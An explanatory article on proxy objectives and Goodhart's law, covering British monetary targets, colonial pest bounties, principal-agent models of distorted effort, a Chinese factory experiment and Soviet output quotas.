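# Proxy Objectives in Economics and Policy: How Partial Performance Measures Distort Behaviour

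## What a proxy objective is, and where Goodhart's law comes from

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone rewards, targets or optimises in place of a goal that nobody can measure in full. For example, governments judge schools by test scores because no one can put a single number on education. Since at least the 1950s, economists, psychologists and management scholars have studied how people behave when rewards depend on such a quantity, and artificial intelligence researchers now ask the same question about systems they train to maximise a score. The best-known answer, called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The record is more mixed than the law suggests, since some targets have badly distorted the work they covered, others have done considerable good, and a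 few have done both.

A parcel company's goal, for example, is to get parcels to the right people, undamaged and reasonably soon. The company cannot watch every doorstep, so it pays its couriers a bonus based on the share of parcels that their scanners record as delivered by 6 p.m. That share is the proxy objective, or proxy for short. The company, which sets the objective, is the principal, and the courier, who acts on it, is the agent.

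The bonus may work as intended, because couriers waste less time and more parcels arrive by six. But a courier can also raise the share in ways the company did not intend. *Effort diversion* moves real effort from the unmeasured parts of the goal to the measured ones. The courier stops carrying heavy boxes up to the fourth floor and uses the time saved to make two more deliveries before the deadline. *Gaming* raises the measure through actions that add nothing to the goal, whether or not they break a rule. If a "sorry we missed you" card takes a parcel out of the count, a courier who is running late can leave cards without ringing the bell. A *threshold effect* appears where only crossing a cut-off counts, so effort goes to the cases just short of it. At a quarter to six, the courier rushes to the addresses still within reach and leaves the parcels that can no longer arrive by six for tomorrow,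 since an hour late and a day late have the same effect on the bonus. *Misreporting* falsifies the measure itself, as when the courier scans a parcel as delivered at 17:58 and drives home with it in the van.

These categories overlap. Misreporting is a dishonest form of gaming, and a threshold effect is often effort diverted to meet a deadline. In practice it matters most whether real work produced the improvement, which the company's spreadsheet doesn't show. Effort diversion achieves something, since more parcels do arrive by six, while gaming achieves nothing.

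### What the Bank of England hoped to control

Goodhart coined the law while he was a monetary adviser at the Bank of England, and it came out of a particular failure. Until 1971, the British authorities restrained credit with ceilings on bank lending, while the big London clearing banks ran a cartel that fixed their interest rates. The ceilings were widely disliked. Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that they froze the structure of the banking system and pushed business into less efficient channels. They were also hard to meet because customers could draw on agreed overdrafts at will, so borrowers determined how fast lending grew at any given moment and the banks could not be sure of staying under a limit.

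In May 1971 the Bank published a consultative document, also called *Competition and Credit Control*, which proposed replacing direct controls with market mechanisms. The authorities would steer credit and money by changing interest rates and trading in government debt. The scheme took effect that September and ended both the ceilings and the cartel.

The final goal was to control inflation, which the Bank hoped to do by managing the stock of money. It used a narrow measure, M1, and a broad one, M3, which also included large interest-bearing deposits. Economists had used past data to estimate equations linking people's holdings of money to incomes and interest rates. If those equations held, the Bank could choose an interest rate and know roughly how much money people would hold. The historian Duncan Needham argues in *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* that the Bank and the Treasury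 were working to unpublished money supply objectives from 1971, five years before a British chancellor announced one.

The equations failed to predict the growth of M3. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England paper, compared the equations' forecasts with what happened between 1971 and early 1974. M1 was far from its forecast in only a few quarters, but M3 as a whole grew persistently faster than predicted. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, calls the equations "spectacularly wrong in 1972". According to Needham (2014), broad money had grown by 72% by December 1973, when the authorities in effect abandoned the policy.

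The old data came from a period when banks had no reason to compete for deposits, because the ceilings stopped them from lending the proceeds and the cartel fixed the rates. After September 1971, banks met demand for credit by bidding for large deposits in the wholesale money markets at whatever rate was necessary. Higher interest rates were supposed to slow the growth of M3, but they could now speed it up. Wholesale deposit rates rose at once while overdraft rates lagged behind, so a large company could sometimes borrow on overdraft, redeposit the money at a higher rate and keep the difference. This practice, called round tripping, added to M3 without any increase in spending. During 1973, M3 grew by 28% and M1 by little more than 5%.

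Goodhart described the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, which he reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). His law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reproduced on a central-banking blog, Goodhart describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He concedes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the equations anyway. But he was struck that, across several countries, the breakdown seemed worst in whichever measure of money the central bank had targeted. The British case fits this pattern, since Britain later chose a version of M3 for its published target. It does not establish that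 targeting caused the breakdown, however, because the authorities freed the banks and began using the money stock to guide policy at the same time, and either change could have broken the equations.

### The corset

On 17 December 1973 the Bank moved back towards direct control with the supplementary special deposits scheme, known as the corset, which Goodhart helped to devise. The scheme ran until February 1975, again for nine months from November 1976, and then for two years from June 1978.

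The Bank of England's review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), describes how the scheme worked. It measured a bank's interest-bearing eligible liabilities, which were essentially its interest-bearing sterling deposits. When the scheme was first in force, these could grow by up to 8% over six months. A bank that exceeded the limit had to deposit a share of the excess with the Bank of England at no interest, on a scale that rose from 5% to 50%. At the top of the scale, a bank that took in another £100 earned no interest on £50 of it, so extra lending could lose money.

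The penalty applied only to deposits on a bank's books. Suppose a manufacturer wanted to borrow £1 million and an insurance company had £1 million to spare. Ordinarily the insurer would deposit the money, the bank would lend it on, and the deposit would count. Under the corset, the manufacturer could instead draw a bill, which is a tradable promise of payment on a fixed date. The bank took on the obligation to honour the bill, and the insurer bought it. The manufacturer still got its money and the insurer still held a claim backed by a bank, but the bank's counted deposits did not rise. The Bank of England called such bills held outside the banks the "bill leak", and the wider practice of doing banking business off the balance sheet "disintermediation". After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, British residents could also deposit with banks overseas and borrow from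 them, and the Bank dropped the scheme the following June.

The corset did fairly well by its own measure. The Bank judged it "largely effective in containing the growth of wholesale deposits", and thought that announcing it might also have helped the government to sell its debt, which would have been a real restraint on money. It also accepted that the scheme had tended to divert banking business into other channels, so that part of the restraint in the recorded figures had no economic substance. This diversion didn't require anyone to break a rule, so it was gaming in the sense above. The scheme used deposits as a proxy for M3, M3 for spending, and spending for inflation, and banks and their customers could get around it by weakening only the first of these relationships.

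Goodhart spoke in Sydney a few months after the corset's first spell ended and before its longest began, so the corset is better read as a later illustration of his law than as its origin.

### Strathern's sentence, and three relatives

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing in 1997 about audit in British universities and drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her claim is much broader than Goodhart's because it covers every measure, including those nobody ever checked against the goal, and has no hedge. Goodhart was writing about relationships observed in data, and he hedged with "tend to". Anyone can test his version by fitting the equation before the policy and checking whether it still predicts afterwards.

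Neither version implies that the goal suffers. The courier's on-time share can become a less accurate measure of service, because some of it now reflects cards pushed through doors, even though service has improved. Showing that a target did harm therefore takes more evidence than showing that the number has become less informative, though critics of targets often infer the first from the second.

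The slogan also combines different causes, which Manheim (2018) separates in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Selecting hard on a proxy weakens its link to the goal even if nobody reacts to the measurement. For example, height goes with skill at basketball, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. Intervening can also break the link. Pupils who sit at the front of a class tend to get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest pupils forward will probably destroy that pattern. The last cause, unlike the first two, involves a motive to exploit the measure. If the teacher awards marks for sitting at the front, pupils have a reason to change seats, and grades become a worse guide to learning.

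Three other writers often mentioned alongside Goodhart were mainly concerned with motive. V. F. Ridgway described the problem well before Goodhart did, in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956). One of his examples was a public employment agency that rated its interviewers on the number of interviews they held. The interviewers held many interviews but spent too little time finding people jobs. Ridgway's particular contribution was to warn that the obvious fix, using several measures instead of one, leaves staff to guess how to trade them off, and that combining them into a single weighted score creates its own problems. He also thought that staff would probably treat even a measure collected purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job.

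The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, stated his law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell remarked that achievement tests in schools can distort teaching as well as the scores. Manheim thinks Campbell probably had the idea before Goodhart.

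In his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr turned attention to the people who set rewards. He pointed out that universities hope for good teaching but promote people for research, so a professor who neglects teaching is acting sensibly and the university is at fault. Kerr argued from examples. In the 1990s, economists used the multitask model to work out how the principal, the party who sets the rewards, should deal with this problem.

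### A suspiciously steady number

In Goodhart's own account, though not in the slogan, the authority that sets a target also wants to show that it has met it. To claim success, it may change its own conduct or ignore others' manipulation of the outcome. Official statistics are therefore a natural place to look for this behaviour, and an article in the Hindustan Times in August 2026 discussed a current case.

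Since 2018, China has published a monthly survey-based urban unemployment rate and set an annual target for it, usually around 5.5%. The rate was 5.2% in July 2026, and it has been at least 5% and below 6% in 99 of 115 months. Even during the pandemic, when American unemployment rose well above 10%, the Chinese rate never exceeded 6.2%.

The rate could be steady without manipulation, because the survey covers only urban workers, and migrants come to the cities when jobs are plentiful and go back to the countryside when they are scarce. Or officials may be keeping the figure near its target, a possibility that Andrew Batson of Gavekal Dragonomics, a consultancy, says "cannot be proved but is difficult to dismiss". Both explanations predict a flat rate, so the flatness alone does not show which is correct.

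An audit measure, meaning a second measure of the same goal that carries no reward, could help. Batson suggests an older count of people who register as unemployed with local authorities. That count was also a government target for decades, and it was uncannily stable. The government then stopped targeting it, and at the end of 2025 it stood at 12.7 million, almost 16% higher than a year earlier. Batson takes this to show that a measure becomes good again when it stops being a target. One annual rise is weak evidence for that, particularly as the government made registration easier in 2020, though Batson finds no rule change that would explain the recent rise. It is still a suspicion, not an established fact, that the surveyed rate is managed.

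### Cobras and rats

The most popular story in this literature has weak support. It says that the government in British-ruled Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, that people bred cobras to collect it, and that the breeders released their snakes when the bounty was cancelled, leaving more snakes than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story in 2001. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, calls it made up. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, reports that a search of newspapers and government records from the period found no documented breeding operation and no prosecution.

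The report did find a real bounty and a persistent rumour. The Madras Presidency began paying two annas per venomous snake in 1872, and the monthly count rose from 74 that March to 425,057 a year later. In May 1873 the government halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. A London newspaper reported that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras for the money, but doubted that they would need to, given how many wild snakes there were to catch. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society, answering a government inquiry, judged breeding in captivity "highly improbable". It traced the rumour to villagers who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. The Friends of Snakes Society is a campaigning body, and its report has not been peer reviewed. The report deals mainly with Madras, Bombay and Bengal, so it does not strictly rule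 out an episode in Delhi, but nobody seems to have produced a contemporary record of one.

Officials did see the incentive. India Office papers described in the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) cover an 1873 trial in Bangalore, in which Dr Edward Nicholson paid 8 annas a cobra and received bags of up to 20 at a time. When he cut the rate to 3 annas, the supply dwindled. He advised against continuing because he concluded that a low reward would make no perceptible difference to the number of cobras, and predicted that a high one would lead people to fetch them from distant places and keep them "alive until required for the market".

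Something close to Nicholson's forecast came true in Hanoi. In the French colonial archives, the historian Michael Vann came across a file of about a hundred daily forms from the spring and summer of 1902, each recording the number of rats killed in the city's districts. The French feared that rats would bring plague from southern China, and the city's new sewers were an ideal habitat for them. The daily count starts at a few hundred, peaks at over 20,000 and ends at zero. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that nothing in the file explained the figures. He needed years of work in other archives to piece the story together.

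The authorities had offered a small bounty per rat, but asked for only the tails because they did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall. After about three months, they noticed live rats without tails. Investigators then found rat farms in the suburban villages and a trade that smuggled rats into Hanoi from across northern Vietnam. People were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed, according to Vann's account to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The tail stood in for a dead rat, and a dead rat for a lower risk of plague, but rat farmers could supply tails without killing rats or reducing that risk. The forms record only totals, so they do not show how many of the rats came from farms.

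## One measured task and one unmeasured: the economic model of distorted effort

Hanoi's authorities paid the same for a rat's tail whether or not the rat was dead. In the early 1990s, economists built models to calculate the loss from this kind of mistake and the best reward to offer when the principal knows the measure is incomplete. Much depends on *incentive strength*, or how much the agent's reward changes when the measure changes by one unit.

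Economists had previously explained weak bonuses mainly by risk. A salesperson's results depend partly on luck, so a large commission makes their income unsteady, and a risk-averse salesperson will want higher average pay in return. The principal therefore offers less than full commission, and less still where luck matters more. But in that model "output" stood for everything the principal cared about apart from wages, and pay could depend on it directly, so the model could not describe rewarding A while hoping for B. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admits to "continuing embarrassment" that the classic model "cannot even express Kerr's title".

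### Baker's model of a distorted measure

In 1992 the Harvard economist George Baker published a model in which the principal can base pay only on a measure that differs from what the principal values. Gibbons's simplified version has two actions and fits the parcel courier well.

The courier's effort is a = (a₁, a₂), where a₁ is effort on reaching doors before six and a₂ is effort on carrying heavy boxes upstairs and handling them gently. The value to the company is f·a, or f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are what a unit of each kind of effort is worth. The measure is g·a, or g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, where g₁ and g₂ are what a unit of each adds to the scanner's count. The courier's disutility from effort is ½|a|², or ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. Pay is s + b(g·a), where s is a fixed salary and b is the incentive strength. Luck also affects the value and the measure, but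 it drops out because the courier is risk-neutral, meaning that only average pay matters.

One more unit of a₁ brings the courier bg₁ in pay and costs a₁ in effort. The courier stops where the two are equal, at a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂, or a = bg in vector form. This choice does not depend on the company's values, f. The measure, g, determines how the courier divides effort between the tasks, so changing the bonus rate, b, changes only the amount of effort.

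The company and courier share a surplus equal to the value produced minus the cost of effort. Wages cancel out because one side pays what the other receives. Substituting a = bg gives a surplus of b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². The gain rises in proportion to b and the cost rises with its square, so the surplus peaks at b = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the company could direct the courier's effort itself, it would choose a = f, giving a surplus of ½|f|². Dividing the first surplus by the second shows that the best bonus achieves a fraction cos²θ of the attainable surplus, where θ is the angle between f and g drawn as arrows from the same point.

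Gibbons writes the best bonus rate b as (|f|/|g|)cos θ to separate scale from alignment. If a new scanner gives ten points per parcel instead of one, the company can divide b by ten and lose nothing. Adjusting b can't fix poor alignment, because it doesn't change the angle θ.

Suppose both kinds of effort are equally valuable but the scanner records only one, so that f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). Ideally the courier would put one unit into each, producing a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. Under the bonus, the courier's effort is (b, 0), with these results:

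| Bonus rate b | Measure | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

The best rate is 1, which yields half the attainable surplus because the angle is 45 degrees and cos² of 45 degrees is one half. At a rate of 2, the courier produces as much value as in the ideal case, but does it all by rushing, and the exhaustion cancels the gain. At a rate of 3, there is a loss. A company that looked only at its scanner data, or even at the total value delivered, would see improvement with each step down the table.

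Suppose the courier can also leave "sorry we missed you" cards, which take some effort and raise the measure but are worth nothing. The lists grow to f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1). The courier's effort is (b, 0, b), with as much effort going into cards as into deliveries, and the surplus is b − b². The best rate falls to ½ and the surplus halves again, to a quarter of what is attainable. If the company hasn't noticed the cards and leaves the rate at 1, the measure doubles from 1 to 2 while the surplus falls from one half to zero.

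Sears had this problem in its car-repair shops, where mechanics earned commission on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they did not need. Sears abolished the commission in 1992, when Californian officials were already preparing to close the shops across the state. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy used the case in a 1994 paper.

In the model, a measure is useful if it induces valuable actions, so it is a natural mistake to choose one because it correlates closely with the goal. In heavy snow, late parcels and unhappy customers both become more common, so the on-time share may track satisfaction closely across the year, but paying for it still won't get any boxes carried upstairs. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. They can move together because the business cycle affects both,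 yet a manager paid on earnings has reason to ignore the long-run investments that only the share price reflects.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by how much it distorts effort and how much risk it puts on the agent, and treats many puzzles about real contracts as trade-offs between the two. For instance, the parcel company could pay its couriers according to an annual customer survey. The survey would take the heavy boxes into account, but each courier's pay would depend mostly on luck.

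In this model, pay rises linearly with the measure, so there are no threshold effects. Many real schemes have thresholds. A courier who earns a yearly bonus for passing a fixed total has no reason to hurry once past it. Division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, and they produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm. Such thresholds encourage gaming even when the measure itself is good.

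### When measured work displaces the rest

In the two-action example, the courier never carries a heavy box at any bonus rate, so the bonus cannot reduce how many he carries. The costs of the two actions are also separate, so rushing does not make carrying boxes any harder. Gibbons notes that this simplification leaves out the case where actions compete for the agent's attention. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom had already built their model around that competition, which changes the advice considerably.

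In the basic set-up of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an agent divides effort between two tasks. Their example is a teacher who teaches basic skills (t₁), which a test can measure with some error, and higher-order thinking (t₂), which nobody can measure. The teacher is risk-averse and receives a salary plus a reward of α₁ for each unit of measured performance. As long as the teacher does some of both tasks, the best reward is

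α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much more tiring an extra unit of one task becomes when the teacher does one more unit of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for time and energy, and negative when doing one makes the other easier. The parameter r measures the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in the test.

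Suppose the principal raises the reward just enough for the teacher to do one more unit of basic skills. Higher-order teaching is now more of a burden, so the teacher cuts it by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, and the principal loses B₂ on each. The formula's numerator is therefore the net value of one more unit of measured effort. The bracket C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ is the increase in the reward needed to get that unit. Multiplying it by rσ² accounts for the extra pay the teacher needs to accept an income that depends more on luck.

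Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² all equal 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best reward is 0.50. Only risk keeps it below 1, as in the older theory. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the best reward falls to 0.29. At 0.9 it is 0.08, because an extra hour of test preparation takes 54 minutes from everything else. If the tasks help each other, with C₁₂ at −0.5, the best reward rises to 0.86.

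A better test would do little to strengthen the bonus. With no measurement error, the three rewards for competing tasks become 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so at the strongest competition, moving from a noisy test to a perfect one raises the best reward only from 0.08 to 0.10. The gain is small because nobody can measure the other task. If that task is valuable enough, the formula even gives a negative reward, but a teacher could escape a penalty on high scores by letting the scores slip. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that zero can then be the best reward for a useful activity, even one that the principal measures perfectly.

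All this assumes, as they say in a footnote, that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without being paid extra for it. Most earlier models assumed that an agent does nothing without incentive pay, which made no difference because the effort an agent would have made anyway did not affect the best contract. The assumption matters a great deal with two tasks, because a bonus can divert effort from unmeasured work only if someone is already doing that work without a bonus, out of interest, pride or habit. If the teacher would do none of it anyway, the best reward with the numbers above goes back to 0.50, however strongly the tasks compete. For the same reason, Baker's model recommends a full-strength bonus for the courier who never carries heavy boxes. The case for weak incentives is therefore strongest where staff are conscientious, and weaker where they already neglect whatever nobody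 checks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result is an extreme case of this reasoning. A homeowner hires a builder and cares about prompt completion, which is easy to measure, and about courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail, which are not. Only total hours matter to the builder, not how they are divided between tasks, and up to some number of hours the builder is content to work without extra pay. If the builder takes no care at all, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, however quickly it is finished. Under these conditions, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for speed, even if the builder is risk-neutral (Proposition 1).

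With no bonus, the builder willingly works some hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for the best mix and get it. With any positive bonus, an hour of speed pays more than an hour of care. Since both are equally tiring, the builder spends no time on care and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for speed is no better, because the builder then does nothing to finish on time and works fewer hours altogether. Even a tiny bonus makes the job worthless because the model assumes that the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes. When they are only close substitutes, as in the teacher's case at 0.9, a small bonus helps a little.

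Holmstrom and Milgrom use the proposition to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and very disruptive, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor its quality. They also mention a simpler explanation: homeowners keep changing their minds about the design, and a completion clause would not hold up under those changes. Both explanations fit the difference between the two kinds of contract.

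### A test in Chinese factories

To test the model directly, a researcher must observe work that the employer cannot. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did light jobs such as packing wall clocks and assembling parts of clock modules. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the goods and did not record who had made the faulty ones. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item, away from the workers or after they had gone home, and to count each worker's defects hour by hour.

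After a period of normal work, every worker spent one round, usually a day, with a bonus and another without. A randomly chosen half had the bonus first. The bonus paid a set amount for each unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% above normal output. In one session, workers earning about 60 to 65 yuan a day took home an average of 25 yuan more. In the round without a bonus, workers received a letter encouraging them to work hard, so that the effect of getting a letter would not be mistaken for the effect of money. The letter alone raised output by about 9%.

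The bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4% compared with the letter. The workers did not know about the inspections, so they were not weighing the risk of being caught. Hong and colleagues did not calculate whether the bonus was profitable, which would depend on the initial defect rate and what each defect cost the factory. The result supports the model's account of how effort moves between tasks, but it does not show whether a fixed wage would have been the better contract.

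These averages combine very different results from different factories. In the three that paid a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. In the other two, where workers already earned piece rates, output rose by only 3.7% and the change in defects was not statistically significant. In the journal version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also report a significant loss of quality only among flat-wage workers. They argue that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit, so a further reward for speed could change little. Before the bonus, the flat-wage workers had been taking care over goods that nobody could trace to them, which is the unpaid effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument requires.

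That comparison deserves less weight than the one between bonus and letter, because each factory had chosen its own pay system, usually to suit its main product, whereas the day a worker had the bonus was random. Hong and colleagues picked tasks that needed little training and were marginal to each factory's business, so workers are unlikely to have sorted themselves by pay system. They concede that years under one system may still have shaped how people work.

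Earlier studies had found much weaker trade-offs, or none. Hossain and List (2012) studied one of the same factories, but with tasks whose quality managers could see, and a bonus for quantity did no detectable harm to quality. In a well-known case at a firm that installs car windscreens, piece rates raised output, but fitters had to replace any faulty windscreen at their own cost. An experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees for punctual reports. They reported faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their reports to the authors, who did not know them, became slightly shorter. The trade-off seems to depend on whether anyone can trace careless work to the person who did it, even when quality does not affect pay.

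### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to weaken the reward, but this also reduces effort on the measured task. The homeowner's fixed fee buys only the hours that the builder gives willingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers who pay weak rewards should rely more on rules, since an agent barred from other activities gives up less by doing the job. An employer can safely let a salesperson on commission run personal errands in working hours, because each errand costs the salesperson commission. An official on a fixed salary loses no pay by running errands, so the employer forbids them. On this view, the rigid rules of bureaucracies are a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure, though they also rule out some activities worth allowing.

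The company can also make the agent the owner of whatever is hard to measure. A courier on a high rate per parcel may wreck the company's van but will look after their own. The company can then pay a high rate for deliveries, and should, because an owner with weak rewards for delivering might spend too much of the day caring for the van. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where franchise holders kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. However, ownership exposes the agent to the risk that the asset will lose value, which they may be badly placed to bear. It also does not protect customers, because neither the company nor the agent can own them.

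An employer may also be able to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical workers and a large number of small tasks, and find that each task should belong to only one worker. One should get all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards and more work, and the other should get the rest, with weaker rewards and a lighter load. A bonus for the first worker then cannot draw effort from the hard-to-measure tasks, since that worker has none. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their model "caricatures the problem" of designing real jobs, because it lets the employer group tasks at will. A parcel company can give heavy boxes to a separate crew, but a factory cannot assign speed and care in making the same clock to different people.

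Where the work can't be divided, a supervisor can often see more than the measure records. At Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's judgement of cooperation, innovation and dependability. At Citicorp, salespeople helped to decide currency traders' bonuses by judging how well the traders had carried out clients' orders. Gibbons, drawing on his 1994 paper with Baker and Murphy, explains the main limit on such schemes. A court can't check whether a worker was cooperative, so it can't make the firm pay the bonus, and the firm could save money by rating everyone poorly at the end of the year. The promise therefore holds only while the firm's reputation with its workers is worth more than the bonuses it would save by breaking its word. This limits the size of the bonus, and the limit is lowest when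 the firm needs its workers least in future. Supervisors can also be unfair or mistaken.

A principal who must rely on formal measures can leave the agent uncertain about how they will count. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates who do not know which part of the subject will come up have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes the opposite case, in which *U.S. News* published the formula for its rankings of American law schools, and schools cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate.

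In their model, an agent has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the principal does not. Some agents find the first task easier and others the second, and no published linear formula can get both types to work on both tasks. Suppose instead that the principal announces two formulas, each favouring a different task, and commits to tossing a coin between them after the work is done. A risk-averse agent then spreads effort across both tasks as insurance, because the easier one might count for little.

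This insurance motive exists only because the scheme makes pay riskier, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk. Ederer and colleagues show that for every randomised scheme, some transparent contract induces the same total effort with less risk to the agent. Secrecy can, however, improve the balance of effort between tasks. This benefit does not justify the added risk if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the agent hardly minds risk, or if the principal has no strong need for balance. Secrecy does best when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other, or when the agent is very averse to risk and the measures contain little error. The model also assumes that the principal measures both tasks and hides only the weights, so randomising between formulas cannot help a task that neither formula includes.

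The most recent proposal keeps the same measures but changes who does the job. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, working paper, February 2026) considers a manager who divides a fixed budget between a goal that the firm can measure well, such as profit, and one that it measures badly, such as environmental benefit. The manager knows more than the firm about what the money will achieve in each area. Strong rewards make the manager act on that knowledge, but rewards tied to a bad measure also encourage spending on whatever raises the score. The firm therefore rewards mostly profit, and the manager gives profit too much of the budget. A larger bonus for the environmental score would only encourage more gaming.

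Chaigneau and Sahuguet propose appointing a manager who cares more about the environment than the firm does. The manager's convictions counteract the bonus, so the firm can reward profit more strongly than it could with a manager who shared its priorities. This departs from Holmstrom and Milgrom, who would weaken all rewards when tasks compete, and from earlier work that favoured hiring people who agree with the organisation's aims. The advantage disappears if the manager has no special knowledge, or if the measures are perfect or useless.

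Such managers are expensive because firms with bad measures compete for them, and because a manager with strong convictions needs extra pay for repeatedly making decisions that go against those convictions. The model predicts that the people most attached to the badly measured goal will earn the most. It also allows a charitable reading of companies that advertise environmental commitments and pay their chief executives almost entirely in shares, a pattern that the legal scholar David Walker called "window dressing" in 2022. A sincere firm may be able to do no better than appoint a committed chief executive and pay in shares, but an insincere firm would also pay in shares. The two differ in whom they appoint, and a board may find a candidate's convictions about as hard to measure as the goal itself.

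## Soviet output targets

From the end of the 1920s, the Soviet state directed almost every factory and farm in the country and judged most of them by their own reports of how much they had produced. The Politburo set priorities, planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, and ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among enterprises. In *Forging Success*, a study of accounting fraud based on party and court archives, Harrison (2010) explains that industrial quotas were usually set in roubles at fixed plan prices, while quotas for food and timber were set by weight or volume. Some factories also had plans in tonnes or numbers of items.

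Superiors usually judged an enterprise by its gross output, including the value of materials bought from others, as a percentage of the plan. What mattered was reaching 100%. The American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed managers who had left the Soviet Union. His 1957 book, cited by Harrison, reports that missing a month's plan by one percentage point cost a factory director a bonus of between 20% and 50% of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200%. Other managers at the factory lost money too, and repeated failure could damage a career. Managers therefore had a very strong incentive to raise output when they were just short of the plan, but a weak one when they were far below it, because an extra tonne would earn them nothing.

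### Tonnes, pieces and roubles

Western economists called these measures "success indicators", as in Alec Nove's *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958). Each unit of measurement encouraged a different kind of waste. A rolling mill with a plan in tonnes can meet it more easily with thick steel sheet than with thin, because each tonne needs less rolling. But the customer usually needs to cover an area, and a tonne of thick sheet covers less. In *The Soviet Economic System* (1977), Nove called it "notorious" that Soviet sheet steel was heavy and thick for this sort of reason. He added that sheet glass was too heavy when planners counted it in tons, and paper too thick. Michael Ellman's *Planning Problems in the USSR* (1973) describes a chemical equipment factory in Tambov that delayed switching to better models because they were lighter.

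Output targets that count items instead of weighing them encourage factories to make small ones. Myles Kelleher's *Social Problems in a Free Society* retells the case of a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes instead of men's shoes in a range of sizes, because it could make more pairs from its leather allotment.

Measuring gross output in roubles lets an enterprise add up unlike products, but it also rewards the use of expensive materials. Suppose a clothing factory makes a coat priced at 100 roubles from 40 roubles' worth of cloth. If it switches to 80-rouble cloth and the price rises to 140, its gross output goes up by 40% with no more sewing. The cloth is also counted twice, because it was already included in the output of the mill that wove it. A declassified CIA study of Soviet growth found that this double counting inflated the official figures, and that the pricing of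 new products inflated them more. If a factory introduced a "new" machine at a higher price, the statistics could record the price rise as real growth. The problem was worst in machinery, where products were complex and hard to compare. The CIA's analysts checked the rouble figures against the output of individual products in physical units and concluded that the overall plans could not have been fulfilled.

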